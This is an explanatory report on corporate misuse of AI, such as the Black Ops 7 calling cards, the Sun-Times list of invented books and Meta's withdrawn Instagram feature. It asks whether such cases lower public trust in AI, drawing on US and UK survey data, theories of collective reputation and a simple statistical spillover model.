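# Corporate Misuse of AI and Public Trust in the Technology

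## What are corporate misuse of AI, public trust and reputation spillover?

Corporate misuse of AI is a company's use of artificial intelligence in a way that many people judge harmful, careless or dishonest. It can damage the company's reputation. It may also reduce public trust in AI, if people who object to what one firm did come to expect more harm from the technology elsewhere. This second effect would be a reputation spillover, which is a change in the reputation of one company, product or technology that results from the conduct of another.

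A dispute over a video game suggests what this might look like. In November 2025, players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, a shooter from the large American publisher Activision, complained that many of its calling cards (small pictures that players earn and display) came from generative AI, software that produces images or text on request. Game developers joined in, PC Gamer (2025) reported. Then Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the US Congress, replied to the social media post that had started the dispute. He said little about the game and instead called for rules to stop companies from using AI "to eliminate jobs to extract greater profits", for artists to have a say and a share of the profits, and for a tax on mass displacement. Activision answered that AI tools support its teams and that people in its studios still lead the creative work.

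Within days, a complaint about some pictures became a complaint about what AI does to work. It is less clear whether the game changed anybody's mind about AI. Khanna had been arguing for regulation since at least the year before, and had also praised some uses of AI, such as translating a politician's speech into constituents' languages. The game's user scores on the review site Metacritic were the lowest in the series, but players also called the campaign terrible and one of the game modes boring.

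### What counts as misuse

Critics accuse companies of misusing AI mainly for three kinds of conduct. The first is labour displacement, where a firm has AI do work that it would otherwise pay people to do. The second is low-quality output, where articles, pictures or customer service are wrong or shoddy because a firm let AI produce them and did not check the result. Critics call this material slop when it is produced in bulk. The third is deceptive use, which covers hiding the use of AI, using it to mislead people, and AI washing, which means falsely claiming or exaggerating the use of AI in a product or business.

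One episode can fall under all three headings, as the backlash over *Call of Duty* did. Players thought the calling cards looked poorly made, and Khanna saw a threat to artists' jobs. There was also a complaint about candour, because the game's store page said only that AI tools "help develop some in game assets", and Activision declined to confirm whether the disputed images were among them, according to Hitmarker's article on the backlash.

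Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, use a broader scheme with five types of AI crisis: authenticity, labour displacement, technical failure, data security and privacy, and discrimination. Complaints about privacy and bias are older than the generative AI boom (one of their examples, an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women, made the news in 2018), but they can damage a company just as badly.

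Labour displacement is harder to classify as misuse than publishing false information or deceiving customers, which hardly anyone openly defends. Many people defend cutting jobs, and would say that a company that automates its call centre has not misused AI. Such cuts are generally legal, and employers have replaced workers with machines for more than two centuries. Where a machine does the work as well for less money, customers may get lower prices and workers may move to jobs where they are more useful.

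The objection to replacing workers with AI is partly about who gains. Khanna objected to companies that eliminate jobs with AI to make more money, and wanted rules to prevent it. The profit share and displacement tax that Khanna also proposed make sense if workers bear a cost that the company ought to help pay. The objection is also about quality. When British Telecom and other large firms announced in 2023 that chatbots would take over much of their call-centre work, Wang and Laufer write, the companies promised efficiency and shorter waits, while unions and employees saw a cost-cutting plan that sacrificed both jobs and service. An AI-attributed layoff, meaning a job cut that the employer or the press explains by AI, may also have had some other cause, in which case the complaint becomes partly one about honesty. Calling displacement misuse therefore reports a judgement that many people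 make, without settling whether they are right.

The drawback of counting conduct as misuse only when many people condemn it is that misuse then makes people think worse of the company responsible almost by definition. The definition does not settle whether they also think worse of AI, and most of the uncertainty is about that question.

### Who did it, and what went wrong

A developer is a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A deployer is a company that uses AI in its own business, whether or not it built the model. The public may not distinguish between the two, and in some cases they are hard to tell apart.

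On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen recommendations were false. Fortune (2025) reported that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and had not checked its output. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, the newspaper had licensed the supplement containing the list from a subsidiary of the magazine company Hearst. The list passed through a writer, a supplier and a publisher, none of whom had built the model.

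The model made up books, a familiar malfunction that AI makers had still not worked out how to detect or stop, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). At each stage, somebody also passed the list on without checking it. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the newspaper's owner, emphasized these human decisions. In an apology quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, she wrote that AI had played a part but "people made choices to allow this to happen". Axios ran the story under a headline about "red flags over AI" and mentioned a recent 20% cut to the paper's editorial staff. Those employees had taken buyouts because the owner was short of money, according to Connecticut Public (2025), so AI was not the stated reason for the cut, though a reader could easily connect the two.

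In July 2026, Meta, here both developer and deployer, launched a feature that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts, then dropped it the same week after complaints about privacy, as The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) recounts. The critics included the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026). They objected to Meta's decision to offer the feature, not to any failure in how it worked.

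Invented books are evidence about language models in general, because other models make things up too. Meta's decision is evidence about Meta, and perhaps about what large companies will try with AI if nobody objects, but it is weak evidence about whether the technology is reliable.

### Trust, and what resembles it

Trust in AI can mean a willingness to rely on AI, or an expectation that it will do more good than harm. Surveys measure both and often call both "trust", but a person can easily have one without the other. For example, someone may rely on a chatbot for recipes and still expect AI to make society worse.

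Trustworthiness concerns whether a company or system deserves trust, as opposed to whether it receives it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified it, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer could still have good reasons for distrust. The insurer earns more if the system overestimates the risk, the customer cannot see how it arrives at a score, and perhaps no machine should make such a serious decision. The paper argues that the incentive alone justifies distrust, even if the insurer never overcharges anyone.

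If that is right, some of the fall in trust after a corporate scandal may be people correcting an opinion that was too generous, rather than damage. To call the fall excessive, one would have to show that people now distrust systems or companies that deserve more trust.

Some philosophers go further and hold that genuine trust is possible only between persons. A car can fail its driver but cannot betray anyone, so on their account people merely rely on machines, and "trusting AI" must mean either relying on it or trusting the people behind it. Paaßen and colleagues add a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who separated risks, which people take by their own decisions, from dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the scoring system, while its customers face a danger because they had no say. From Luhmann's perspective, it makes no sense to expect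 trust from them. Survey questions rarely make clear whether respondents are answering as users of AI or as people affected by others' use of it.

Trust in AI companies, support for regulation and use of AI are often treated as measures of trust in AI, but none is a reliable one. Trust in AI companies concerns the motives and competence of firms, and a person can think a tool is excellent and its maker greedy. People can support regulation and still have high hopes for the technology, as Khanna does. Use depends on convenience, employers' requirements and whether alternatives exist. Even a refusal to use AI may be conditional. *Customers Are Ditching Companies* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in a poll for Parloa, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, few respondents trusted AI with complex requests, but most said they would probably accept a system that solved their problem nine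 times out of ten.

### From one company to the whole technology

Reputation can suffer at three levels: the company, the industry and the technology. People can think worse of Activision, of other firms in its industry, or of AI itself or some part of it, such as image generators. "Industry" here could mean other game publishers or other firms that sell AI. An industry has a collective reputation, which each member's conduct affects. Arguably AI has one too, although it has no list of members and nobody can apologise on its behalf.

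Wang and Laufer focus mainly on the industry. They describe crisis spillover as "guilty by association", and one of their cases is Levi Strauss, which announced in 2023 that it would use AI-generated fashion models. Critics accused the company of wanting to hire fewer human models, and the controversy soon reached Target, Kohl's and Shein. The article is conceptual. It draws on cases where spillover seemed to have happened and does not measure opinion before and after, so it is more useful for identifying where spillover might occur than for estimating how common it is.

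The claim that corporate misuse lowers trust in AI can be broken into four steps:

1. A company uses AI in a way that many people would judge harmful, careless or dishonest.
2. People hear about it, and hear that AI played a part.
3. They think worse of the company as a result.
4. They think worse of AI as a result.

Good evidence of the conduct would be documents or an admission like Buscaglia's, but often there is neither, as with the calling cards. The later steps can happen even if the conduct did not, because people who wrongly believe that a company replaced its staff with AI may react just as strongly as if it had.

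Evidence of publicity has to show that people knew of the case, which researchers can find out by asking them. The false reading list was in print for two days before anyone noticed, and if nobody had, it would not have affected any reputations. Journalists can also do some of the generalising for their readers by grouping cases together. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, covered Meta's Instagram tool alongside a Google Earth feature that lasted a day and the slop that Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube were trying to clear from their platforms. Fortune discussed the reading list alongside earlier embarrassments at *Sports Illustrated* and the news company Gannett. Wang and Laufer advise managers to look for spillover by collecting news reports and social media posts that mention a crisis. A count of these is good evidence of publicity but much weaker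 evidence of changed opinion, since those who post may be a small minority who had already made up their minds.

Judging the effect on the company requires ratings, sales or opinions from before and after, and a way to separate the effect of the AI from that of everything else people disliked. The scores for *Black Ops 7* don't separate these effects.

The step to AI is the hardest to establish. Researchers would have to ask about AI in general and compare people who know of the conduct with similar people who do not. They would also have to rule out the reverse order, in which people already hostile to AI become angry with a company. Something like this probably happened on the New York subway in autumn 2025, when the start-up Friend advertised a $129 AI pendant that listens to its owner's conversations. The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025) reports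 that one person who defaced the posters wrote "AI is burning the world around you", a view unlikely to have come from an advert for a pendant. People also do not have to go through the steps in order, since a reader might forgive the *Sun-Times* and blame the chatbot.

### What each type of study can show

Most of the evidence comes from three types of study, each suited to different questions. A survey of a representative sample shows how common an opinion is, and whether people who distrust AI companies also tend to distrust AI. A survey alone cannot show which attitude came first, or whether something else, such as a general suspicion of big business, causes both.

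A vignette experiment deals with that problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short scenario, such as one where a publisher's artwork comes from AI and another where it comes from human artists, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in the answers must come from the difference between the versions. But the scenario is usually invented, the researchers measure the reaction within minutes, and every participant has to read the story, so the experiment skips the publicity step. An effect found in the laboratory may be weaker or shorter-lived outside it.

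A before-and-after study tracks how opinion changes around a real event. It can detect changes that matter outside the laboratory, and repeated measurements can show whether they last. However, other events can also affect opinion over the same period. With polls taken before and after the release of *Black Ops 7*, researchers could have separated the game's effect from that of other AI news that month only if they had also tracked a comparable group of people who had not heard about the game.

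## What do surveys show about trust in AI and in AI companies?

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. The overall level of worry has hardly changed since then, although adults under 30 have become more worried and those aged 50 to 64 have become less worried. Confidence in AI companies is low and has also stayed level. Many more people have started using AI over the same period, so growing use does not show that trust is growing.

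### Concern about AI in the United States

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked a representative panel of US adults much the same question since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents choose whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew surveyed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. The 2026 margin of error was 1.8 percentage points, so the last small rise may be due to chance.

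The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. The different wording probably had little effect, because 38% gave the same answer to the current wording in December 2022. The share then jumped to 52% by early August 2023.

The table gives the percentage of each age group who felt more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
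| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Among adults under 30, concern has risen by 16 points since 2024, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. People aged 50 to 64 have moved in the opposite direction since 2023. The two shifts roughly cancel out, so the overall figure has changed little.

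Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell nine points after 2023, to 50% in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since the series began, but that gap has now closed.

People can be concerned about AI without expecting the worst. A second Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, comes closer to measuring trust, in the sense of expecting more good than harm. It asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact, which is less than a majority but more than twice the 16% who expected a positive one. Another 31% thought the good and bad would balance, and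 13% were not sure.

Most Americans think that AI is moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% thought the pace about right and 2% chose "too slowly". AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% gave that answer, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right" and 8% said AI was developing too slowly, four times Pew's figure. These differences are more likely to come from the answer options than from a shift in opinion over the seven months between the surveys. Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up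 to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided.

The polls agree much less about who holds this view. Labow found a wide gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), but when YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI for *The Economist* at the end of May, the gap was only five points (71% to 66%). The polls also disagree about age. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 or over. YouGov found adults under 45 slightly more likely than older adults to call the pace about right, and Pew found almost no difference by age. The evidence that young Americans have turned against AI therefore comes from questions about concern and expected harm. That evidence is fairly strong, because concern has kept rising over several rounds of the same survey.

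### Confidence in the companies

In August 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Both times, 59% answered "not too much" or "none".

The public seems more doubtful than hostile in the full answers to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Asked about their confidence in companies, 21% had none at all, 38% had "not too much", a quarter had "some", and only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) combined the first two groups into 59% who "distrust companies". Having no confidence does amount to distrust, but someone with "not too much" may only want a company to prove itself first. Treating the other 41% as trusting would be just as misleading.

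The overall share of people who lacked confidence in companies stayed the same only because the parties moved in opposite directions. Gottfried and colleagues found that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) The share who lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI shifted more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The president changed between the two surveys, which may explain much of this.

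Within each party, opinions of AI and of AI companies have recently moved together. Republicans have become less concerned about the technology and less doubtful of the companies, while Democrats have become more concerned and more doubtful. People's opinions of the companies may be influencing their opinions of AI, or party loyalty may be shaping both. These surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

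The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation survey, also found a growing partisan divide over AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of these companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them. In the same poll, however, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. If both findings are right, a fair number of Democrats came to view the technology more favorably even as Democrats overall came to view AI companies less favorably.

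Pew's phrase "develop and use" covers both developers and deployers. A respondent might have been thinking of OpenAI, or of an insurer that uses a chatbot to reject claims. This breadth suits an inquiry into corporate misuse, since most of the companies that could misuse AI did not build it, but we can't tell from the 59% which kind of company people doubt. YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) put a narrower question to 5,697 adults in Britain in January 2025. It specified companies "that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", which leaves out most deployers.

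Low confidence in companies should also be compared with confidence in other institutions, because Americans have little confidence in many of them. More Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI (67%) than doubt that companies will behave responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 39% of adults trusted neither, and each party had the support of fewer than a quarter.

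### Other industries and other countries

In autumn 2026 YouGov compared British attitudes towards AI firms with attitudes towards other industries. About three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, as Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. Many people regard those industries' products as harmful in themselves, so a better rating than theirs is a modest achievement.

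In July and August 2025, the research firm GlobeScan asked nearly 32,000 people in many countries how well different industries fulfil their responsibilities to society compared with other industries. Trellis' *AI companies face uneven public perceptions* reports that AI companies ranked high in China and Kenya and quite low in Canada and France. In Britain and the United States, "technology and computer companies" ranked near the top, while AI companies ranked much lower.

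The gap is odd, because several of the largest AI developers, including Google and Microsoft, are technology companies. Many respondents must have had some of the same firms in mind both times, and rated them lower when they were labeled "AI". Trellis concludes that the public is deliberately distinguishing between parts of the technology sector. That may be right, but people may also have reacted to the word "AI". If so, some of the distrust starts with AI and spreads to the companies, which is the reverse of the spillover this report examines.

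Rankings help in comparing countries because they correct for people in some places judging all companies harshly, but they don't show the absolute level of trust. AI companies rank high in China, which means Chinese respondents thought better of them than of most other sectors. Those respondents may trust AI companies a lot or only moderately. Trellis interprets the result as a sign that people there accept AI's role in economic development, which is plausible, though GlobeScan asked about companies' responsibilities to society.

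Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is the widest comparison of public concern, covering views on the increased use of AI in daily life in 25 countries. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The United States, where about half were mainly concerned, was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. American figures are therefore a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. Across the 25 countries, older people were more likely to be concerned, as they were in America until recently. Concern was also more common among women, people with less education and people who use the internet less.

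### Why the answers do not form one trend

Combining answers to different survey questions can exaggerate the rise in distrust of AI. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2024, 59% lacked confidence in companies, and in September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. A graph of these three figures would show a steady rise, but the increase from 2024 onwards would come entirely from changing the question. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew's figure for concern rose by one point and its figure for confidence in companies did not change.

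"Concerned", "distrust" and "unfavourable" describe different attitudes. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs to AI, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. His concern implies some faith in the technology's competence, since the trucks could replace him only if they could drive.

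Distrust of AI can be much narrower than concern about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that "trust in AI remains low", based on a question about how much of the time people think they can trust "the information generated by AI". That question is about accuracy, so an engineer who knows how often chatbots make things up might answer "only some of the time" and still be delighted with AI in general.

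YouGov's questions asked for opinions of companies, so unfavourable answers may have little to do with how well the companies' products work. King's College London found that 65% of the UK public and 58% of employers expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. These respondents expect AI to produce benefits, but many of them may resent who will get them.

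The scales differ as well. Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, so an answer can change when only one of those feelings does. Someone who felt both equally in 2021 and has since lost the excitement now counts as "more concerned than excited" without being any more worried. This has probably happened to some extent, since the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9% between 2021 and 2026, and the share who felt both equally fell from 45% to 37%. On a confidence scale, each person rates one thing on its own. In a ranking of industries, AI companies can fall because banks' reputation improves, even if their own stays the same.

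It is safer to compare answers only when the same pollster asked the same population the same question. For the United States, that leaves Pew's annual figures on concern about AI and its two readings on AI companies. Two readings are too few to show much of a trend, since confidence could have dropped sharply after a scandal in 2025 and recovered by the following February without changing either figure.

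### Using a technology one distrusts

In 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew they had used an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, and in February 2026, 49% said they use one. The earlier question was whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and the later one whether they "ever use" one, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped would have counted in 2024 but probably not in 2026. The real growth may therefore be larger than 16 points. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers a shorter period and measures how often people use AI for personal activities. The share who never do fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

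About half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports another YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could.

Such pairs of figures do not prove that the same people use AI and distrust it, because the 49% of Americans who use chatbots and the 40% who expect AI to harm society could in principle be separate groups. Among adults under 30, the two groups must overlap. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of this age group use chatbots and 48% expect AI to have a negative impact on society. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% belong to both groups. In the February survey, 71% of all adults thought that AI would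 make their personal information less secure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least a fifth of adults must both use them and expect this. The real overlap is probably a good deal larger than these minimums.

Unfamiliarity does not explain why young adults are so negative about AI, since two thirds of those under 30 have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of adults aged 65 and over. The older group is also more often undecided about AI's effect on society (21%, compared with 8% of those under 30).

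People use AI they distrust partly because they get the benefits themselves, while many of the harms they fear would fall on society. In a Pew Research Center survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Adults as a whole are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally. On the personal question, 31% expect the effect to be for the worse and 23% for the better, and the gap is much wider for society. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, told Ortutay and Sanders about being deeply concerned over what it does to children. Stewart can check an assignment before handing it out, but has no such control over what AI does to teenagers elsewhere.

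People have little choice about some of their AI use. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines show without anyone asking for them. Among workers, 38% use chatbots for their jobs, and some of their employers presumably expect it.

Competition may also lead people to use generative AI while wishing it didn't exist. A student who gave it up alone would lose its help while classmates kept it, so that student might sensibly use it every day and still vote to ban it. This would explain why young Britons can be so keen to get rid of generative AI when, as TechRadar notes, other studies suggest that they are among its most active users.

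In a survey by King's College London, about four in ten of the UK public viewed AI negatively, yet more people agreed than disagreed that they would use it in future. Corporate misuse could therefore have damaged trust in AI even though use is rising.

Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots. When Pew asked Americans who do not use them why, 45% said a major reason was that they did not trust chatbots to give accurate information, and 54% cited concern about how their personal information would be used. The most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%, while 29% said they did not know how to use chatbots. People are not always good judges of their own motives, and someone with no use for a chatbot may still cite accuracy as a reason. Two thirds of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

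## Why might people blame AI as a whole for one company's conduct?

Most people hear about many more AI products than they use. They may have only news about another company's AI to help them judge an unfamiliar product. Relying on that news makes sense if AI products, or the companies that use them, are much alike, but it misleads people if the products and companies differ more than they realise. People may instead blame only the company and think no worse of the technology.

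### When one case seems to reveal the rest

Perceived homogeneity is the belief that members of a category are so alike that people can judge the rest by one. Psychologists have found that people usually see more similarity in groups they do not belong to than in their own. A nurse who has met both careful and careless nurses is unlikely to condemn nursing over one scandal, but may not have such variety in mind when reading about a hedge fund. Most of the public are outsiders to AI companies in the same way. The finding may not apply to AI products, which are not social groups, but unfamiliarity could have the same effect, because someone who has tried one chatbot has little idea how much chatbots vary.

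A related idea is diagnosticity, or how much people think a case reveals about its category. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a scandal at one brand damages beliefs about the whole product category and about competing brands. *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019) explains the theory behind this work with the example of contaminated beef at McDonald's. The news would probably hurt other fast-food chains only if it made customers think of those chains and they believed the problem was relevant to those chains too, rather than peculiar to McDonald's.

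People generalize more readily from bad news than from good news because they find bad news more informative. Even a careless company gets most things right, so a success does little to distinguish it from a careful one. A newspaper that prints an accurate reading list with AI's help therefore adds almost nothing to public trust in the technology, while a false list may reduce that trust considerably.

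Stories about AI failures also tend to make people think of AI as a category, because "AI" is often in the headline. That label may matter more than any real connection between products. *Categories as Bulkheads*, a study of Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, attributes the pattern of damage to the categories people used. According to the study, the scandal did not spread through the whole Volkswagen group because it was not obvious which brands the group owned. Similarly, few people know which model an AI product runs on. A fault in one model might therefore hurt the reputation of an unrelated product with "AI" in its name but not that of another product that uses the same model.

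### A reputation that members share

People also fall back on a group's record when they cannot see what an individual member has done. The economist Tirole (1996) modelled this formally in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his theory, a collective reputation affects behaviour when customers know part of each member's past. If they knew all of it, they could ignore the group, and if they knew none of it, no member would gain a better name by behaving well.

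Tirole's 1993 working paper uses corruption as its main example. In each period an employer meets a new worker and offers either a valuable task, which a dishonest worker could ruin, or a less valuable one, where cheating does less damage. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. The employer may not discover that a worker has cheated before, so a clean record is weak evidence of honesty, and the employer also considers how honest workers are in general.

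Tirole then supposes that cheating is unusually profitable for a single period. Those who cheat now have bad records, so they have less reason to be honest afterwards. New workers arrive with clean records, but employers cannot tell them apart from older workers whose cheating nobody has discovered, so they distrust the newcomers too. If this suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers no longer gain from being honest and start cheating as well. The rise in corruption becomes permanent, and new members suffer for what Tirole calls the "original sin" of their elders. A short crackdown does not undo the damage, because employers regain confidence only after enough periods without corruption.

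Suppose readers can see that a publisher uses AI but not how carefully it checks the results. After seeing enough poor AI-generated work, they could come to think less of every publisher that uses AI. A publisher that pays for thorough checks then gets little credit for them and may decide to save the money, which would make the readers' distrust accurate even though it began as an overreaction.

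Better technology might not be enough to restore trust in AI. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) extended Tirole's model of group reputation and found that a group with a poor reputation may not benefit when conditions improve, while a group with a strong one can keep it when conditions get worse.

The theory fits AI best where distrust hurts companies. In Tirole's model, distrusted workers lose the better jobs, but an insurer whose customers cannot easily leave may lose very little. Companies can also avoid the group's reputation by not mentioning that they use AI. Tirole points out that a car manufacturer, unlike its buyers, knows who assembled each car and can dismiss careless workers to protect the brand. AI has no equivalent enforcer who can stop a careless company from using it.

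### How much should one failure count?

A simple statistical model shows how much bad news about company A should lower trust in company B. In the model, each company's quality has two parts. One part is shared by every company that uses AI, and might include a flaw common to all language models. The other is specific to the company, such as how carefully it checks what the models produce. People are uncertain about both, with a variance of *t* for the shared part and *s* for the specific part.

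People learn about company A from a news report. The report may be misleading, or may describe conduct that was unusually bad for the company, so it contains an error with variance *n*. The surprise is the gap between what people expected of A and what the report suggests.

To revise a belief, one divides the covariance between the report and the quality in question by the variance of the report. (This is the best possible rule if all the quantities follow normal distributions.) The report reflects the shared part, A's own part and the error, so its variance is *t* + *s* + *n*. Its covariance with A's quality is *t* + *s*. Its covariance with B's quality is only *t*, because the shared part is all that A and B have in common. This gives two results:

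- Belief about A should move by (*t* + *s*) / (*t* + *s* + *n*) of the surprise.
- Belief about B should move by *t* / (*t* + *s* + *n*) of the surprise.

| | Companies mostly differ (*t* = 1, *s* = 3, *n* = 1) | Companies mostly alike (*t* = 3, *s* = 1, *n* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in belief about A | 80% of the surprise | 80% of the surprise |
| Change in belief about B | 20% of the surprise | 60% of the surprise |

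Suppose people rate companies A and B at 70 out of 100, and then a report suggests that A deserves only 50. The surprise is 20 points, so A's rating should fall by 16 points to 54, whether companies mostly differ or are mostly alike. B's rating should fall to 66 if they mostly differ and to 58 if they are mostly alike. The fall may be unfair to B, which has done nothing wrong, but people would be mistaken to leave its rating at 70, so spillover can be rational.

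The report contains no information about what is specific to B, so B's rating falls only because people think less of what all the companies share. In this model, that drop is the loss of trust in AI itself.

Dividing the change for B by the change for A gives *t* / (*t* + *s*), which is a quarter in the first case and three quarters in the second. This ratio doesn't depend on the error in the report. Researchers who measured both changes could therefore estimate how alike people believe the companies to be, and then check whether the companies are that alike. A fall in trust in B is not enough to show that people have overreacted.

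Scandals at different companies should damage trust in other companies far more than repeated scandals at one. Suppose that companies mostly differ from one another, and that ten reports, with independent errors, each show conduct worse than people expected by the same amount. If the reports concern ten different companies, trust in an eleventh should fall by 71% of that amount. If they all concern company A, trust in any other company should fall by only 24% of it, because people have learned a great deal about A and little about anyone else.

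That calculation depends on the ten companies being a fair sample. Journalists report failures more often than uneventful successes, so a reader who forgets this will generalise too far. Under the model, scandals also reduce trust in AI most among people who expected better, because those who already thought that companies would misuse AI learn little from another example.

The model applies only if companies have some trait in common, while Tirole's theory has no such requirement. In his theory, new workers are no more dishonest by nature than earlier ones, and they inherit a bad reputation only because of what others did before them. Both explanations can be true of AI.

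### Are AI systems really alike?

Many AI products run on a small number of underlying models, so a fault in one model can appear in products from unrelated companies. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), of the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, tested how far different models fail on the same cases. In one of their examples, several hospitals separately build systems to set drug doses but train them on similar public data, so all of the systems could give patients wrong doses at the same time.

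Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. Among image classifiers, two networks of a type designed for images made very similar mistakes, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other types of model. The researchers also trained eight language models to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Correlated errors were more widespread among these models than among the image classifiers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language models' similar architecture.

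These results support some generalisation from one language model to another, but less from language models to other kinds of AI, such as face recognition. They are at best a rough guide to commercial products, because the language models were small, all eight learned the task from the same data, and the researchers did not try to make them as accurate as possible.

Companies that use the same AI model can have different policies. In the worked model, the shared part is large for invented facts, such as the books on the *Sun-Times* list, and smaller for the decision to publish without checking.

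Companies' policies may still have more in common than this suggests, because companies often face the same incentives. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that decide whom to trust, such as with a loan. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, much of the harm falls on that person. Lenders therefore have reason to set their systems to refuse doubtful cases, even though this turns away more honest people. The same reasoning applies to employers who screen for time-wasting and agencies that look for fraud.

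If Knowles and colleagues are right, one bad experience with such a system is decent evidence about others, even if a different company runs them on a different model. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because a lender with human clerks would have the same incentive and a system that helps someone learn French would not.

### What people think AI is

People can generalise to "AI" only if they have some idea of what it includes. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports which technologies first came to mind when people in Pew's February 2026 survey thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots or named a particular one. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*; 7% mentioned images and videos; and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. No other answer had more than 4%.

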